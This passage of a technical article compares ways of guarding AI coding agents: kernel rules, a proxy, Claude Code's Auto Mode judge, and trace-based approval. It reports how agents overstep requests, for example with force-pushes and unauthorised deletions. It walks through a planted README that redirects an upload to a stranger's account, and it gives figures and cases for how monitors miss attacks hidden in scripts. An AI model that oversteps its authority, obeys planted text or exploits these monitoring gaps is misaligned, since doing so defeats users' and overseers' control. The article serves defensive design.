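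Kyvvu's co-founder, Maurits Kaptein, objects to security gateways that read model traffic because they receive only what the model proposes, not what the harness executes. AgentSight partly addresses this by adding kernel events. Kyvvu has the same problem one step later, because the harness executes `python3 publish.py` but the upload happens inside the script. Kaptein acknowledged to IO+ that controlling only some actions can give a false sense of safety.

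### Letting a model write the policy

Someone still has to decide what both kinds of check should forbid. ActPlane has a model decide, because many rules depend on project or task details that a fixed policy leaves out. How much to trust the result depends on when the rule was loaded.

Zheng and colleagues treat only the higher-authority rules, loaded before the agent starts, as safety guarantees. A rule that the agent adds for itself during the task provides only "compliance assistance", which assumes that the agent is fallible but cooperative.

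An agent's own rules can be useful on those terms. After reading a project, an agent might forbid itself to commit until a particular test has passed, then forget the test an hour later. ActPlane would remind it or stop the commit. In the trial on 21 complete coding tasks, the policy-writing agent submitted 110 rule changes during the work, so it evidently found details it hadn't covered at the start.

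The assumption that the agent will cooperate fails under prompt injection. If the website agent has already accepted the README's false announcement, it could write a rule that allows uploads only to the stranger's account, and the kernel would enforce that rule as written.

In the office-task experiment, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by having a separate agent write the rules beforehand, without reading untrusted material. A planted README can't mislead that agent, but the agent also can't get the account name from a genuine README.

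After reading the README, the agent could propose a rule for a person to approve. The person would have to check the account using a source other than that README before a privileged process loaded the rule.

### Asking a model before each action

In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a model makes the approval decisions that the harness used to ask the user to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the old approval prompts and tended to stop paying attention to them. In August 2026, Anthropic began making Auto Mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

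Auto Mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without consulting the judge. The judge reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same evidence with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. With both stages, the figure fell to 0.4%.

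The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision. It also withholds the tools' outputs so that text planted in them can't reach the judge directly. A separate detector scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

This makes the user the main source of authority. *Ajar* (2026) describes tests in which Auto Mode allowed every call it reviewed when the instruction was in the user's own message. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists exceptions that the judge should refuse even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Project files have less authority. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch Auto Mode on, which is sensible because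 a stranger may have written that file.

If the user never mentioned a name, a judge that doesn't see the tools' outputs can't determine whether the agent found that name during its work or made it up. In both versions of the upload, the user never mentioned the website's account name.

### How often the judge is wrong

Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of Auto Mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, on the 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs they used for Tether. In a second test, they also gave the judge Tether's policy and its lists of permitted files and hosts.

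| Collection | Setting | Attacks caught | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | With the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | With the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| Both | Default | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Both | With the policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

By default, the judge mostly raised false alarms over file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. Giving it the policy cut these by almost two thirds, but the judge then let through some requests to unlisted hosts, and its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts both with and without the policy.

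The overall false-alarm rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since LinuxArena supplied 86% of the harmless runs. The comparison also favours Tether, because the researchers kept only runs that Tether could trace and had refined its policy on the same two collections.

Anthropic reports that the judge missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

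Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate is per tool call, while the 9.7% rate in the Tether experiment is per run, so the two are not directly comparable. If errors were independent, a harmless run of 25 calls at Anthropic's rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A wrongly refused call usually just leads to a retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Auto Mode prompts the user.

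In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Auto Mode supplies the user's request, which kernel events lack, but the judge can still misjudge how much that request permits.

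Vague requests make the problem much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test built from four administrative tasks, such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The test varied how precisely the user named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond the request, and Auto Mode missed 81% of them. It also blocked about 20% of the authorised actions. Some of the misses occurred because 93 actions never reached the judge, but the judge still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did. Another model supplied most of the labels, with some human checking. The test also deliberately concentrated on ambiguity, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

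People may be worse than Auto Mode at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real data to lose. They also refused fewer commands as the session went on, from about 17% at first to about 5% after 50 prompts.

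Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with Auto Mode on. But the test is weak evidence about the judge, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with Auto Mode off. In a more informative trial, the safety company Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then changed the judge, mainly by giving it facts such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

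### Showing the judge what a command did

System-call traces can show the judge what a script does when the command text does not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile a project. A file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes. In one folder it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and its history, but a judge that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases.

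Their system, Caper, runs each command before asking for approval:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access, and runs the command there under strace.
2. It reduces the trace to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files. For small text files, the report also shows what changed in the text.
3. A model compares this report with the user's task.
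4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one recorded case, an agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked dependencies. The script read the project's `.env` file and tried to contact outside addresses. Caper reduced the 165-kilobyte trace to a 3.4-kilobyte report, and the judge blocked the command because a dependency check needs neither action.

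Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. On SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the existing systems. Each system attempted each task once, and the researchers built the first set of tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses.

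The twins show the value of the trace because they differ only in their effects. Testing whether a judge understands permission requires keeping the operation fixed and changing the authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this by presenting each of its scenarios to guard models in four authorisation contexts.

Caper could help with the login-page attack described earlier. Its report would show `readers = "world"` in the edited file, and the judge could compare that with a request to repair the page. The website upload is harder because it cannot be undone and Caper's container has no network, so `publish.py` would fail to connect. Caper's judge also reads earlier tool outputs, which Anthropic removes, so it receives the planted comment along with an instruction not to obey such text.

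### Products that combine the layers

Security companies now sell similar combinations. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* describes a product that the security vendor Sysdig released in November 2026. Sysdig says the product assesses the agent's goal, its recorded behaviour and the systems its credentials give access to. It takes the goal from inside the harness and the behaviour from the kernel. According to Sysdig, it blocks forbidden actions before they run, kills any process that gets past the block, and keeps a record that a hijacked agent can't alter.

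The added credential information is useful because kernel events can show that a process opened a key file, but not whether the key gives access to a test database or the company's live systems. Sysdig also says the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, which fits the earlier examples of one command starting several programs.

Sysdig's chief technology officer argues that a mismatch between what an agent reports doing and what it does counts as a detection. This check would expose a tool that lies about its work, but not the hijacked upload, in which the agent can truthfully report that it changed the account, ran the script and published the pages. The announcement gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms, so these remain a vendor's claims.

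### The website upload through three layers

The company could assemble its own version from parts already described.

- **A kernel rule** lets the harness and its descendants connect only to a proxy. A privileged process loads the rule before the agent starts.
- **The proxy** decrypts each upload, reads the account name and compares it with a list of the company's accounts. The agent can't change the list. The proxy holds any upload to an unlisted account.
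- **A judge** receives the employee's messages, the agent's tool calls and the details of any upload that the proxy is holding. It can allow the upload, refuse it or ask the employee.

| Event | Kernel rule | Proxy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script uploads to the company's usual account | Allows the connection | Allows the upload | Has nothing to decide |
| A program tries to contact another host directly | Refuses | Receives nothing | Has nothing to decide |
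| The script uploads to the stranger's account | Allows the connection | Holds the upload | Can tell that the employee never named the account |
| The script uploads to `staffsite-2`, which a colleague has just opened | Allows the connection | Holds the upload | Can tell that the employee never named the account |
| The agent opens the internal website to everyone while repairing the login page | Has no rule about file contents | Receives nothing until the next upload | Can compare the edit with the request, if the harness submits it |

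For the usual account, the kernel rule and the proxy are enough, and nobody has to interpret the employee's request.

The last event needs the judge, but under Auto Mode's ordinary rules the judge wouldn't review the edit when the agent made it, because the file is inside the project. The company would have to send such edits to the judge too, and accept some false alarms and delays.

The judge can't tell the stranger's account from the colleague's, because the employee mentioned neither and anyone could have written the note in the README, so the judge should ask the employee.

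Unlike an ordinary approval prompt, that question arises only for unlisted accounts and concerns a fact that someone can check. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which gives some reason to expect a more careful answer. To answer "Does `staffsite-2` belong to us?", the employee can look it up with the storage provider or ask the colleague who runs the website. If it does, an administrator can add the account to the list, and the proxy will allow the next upload without asking.
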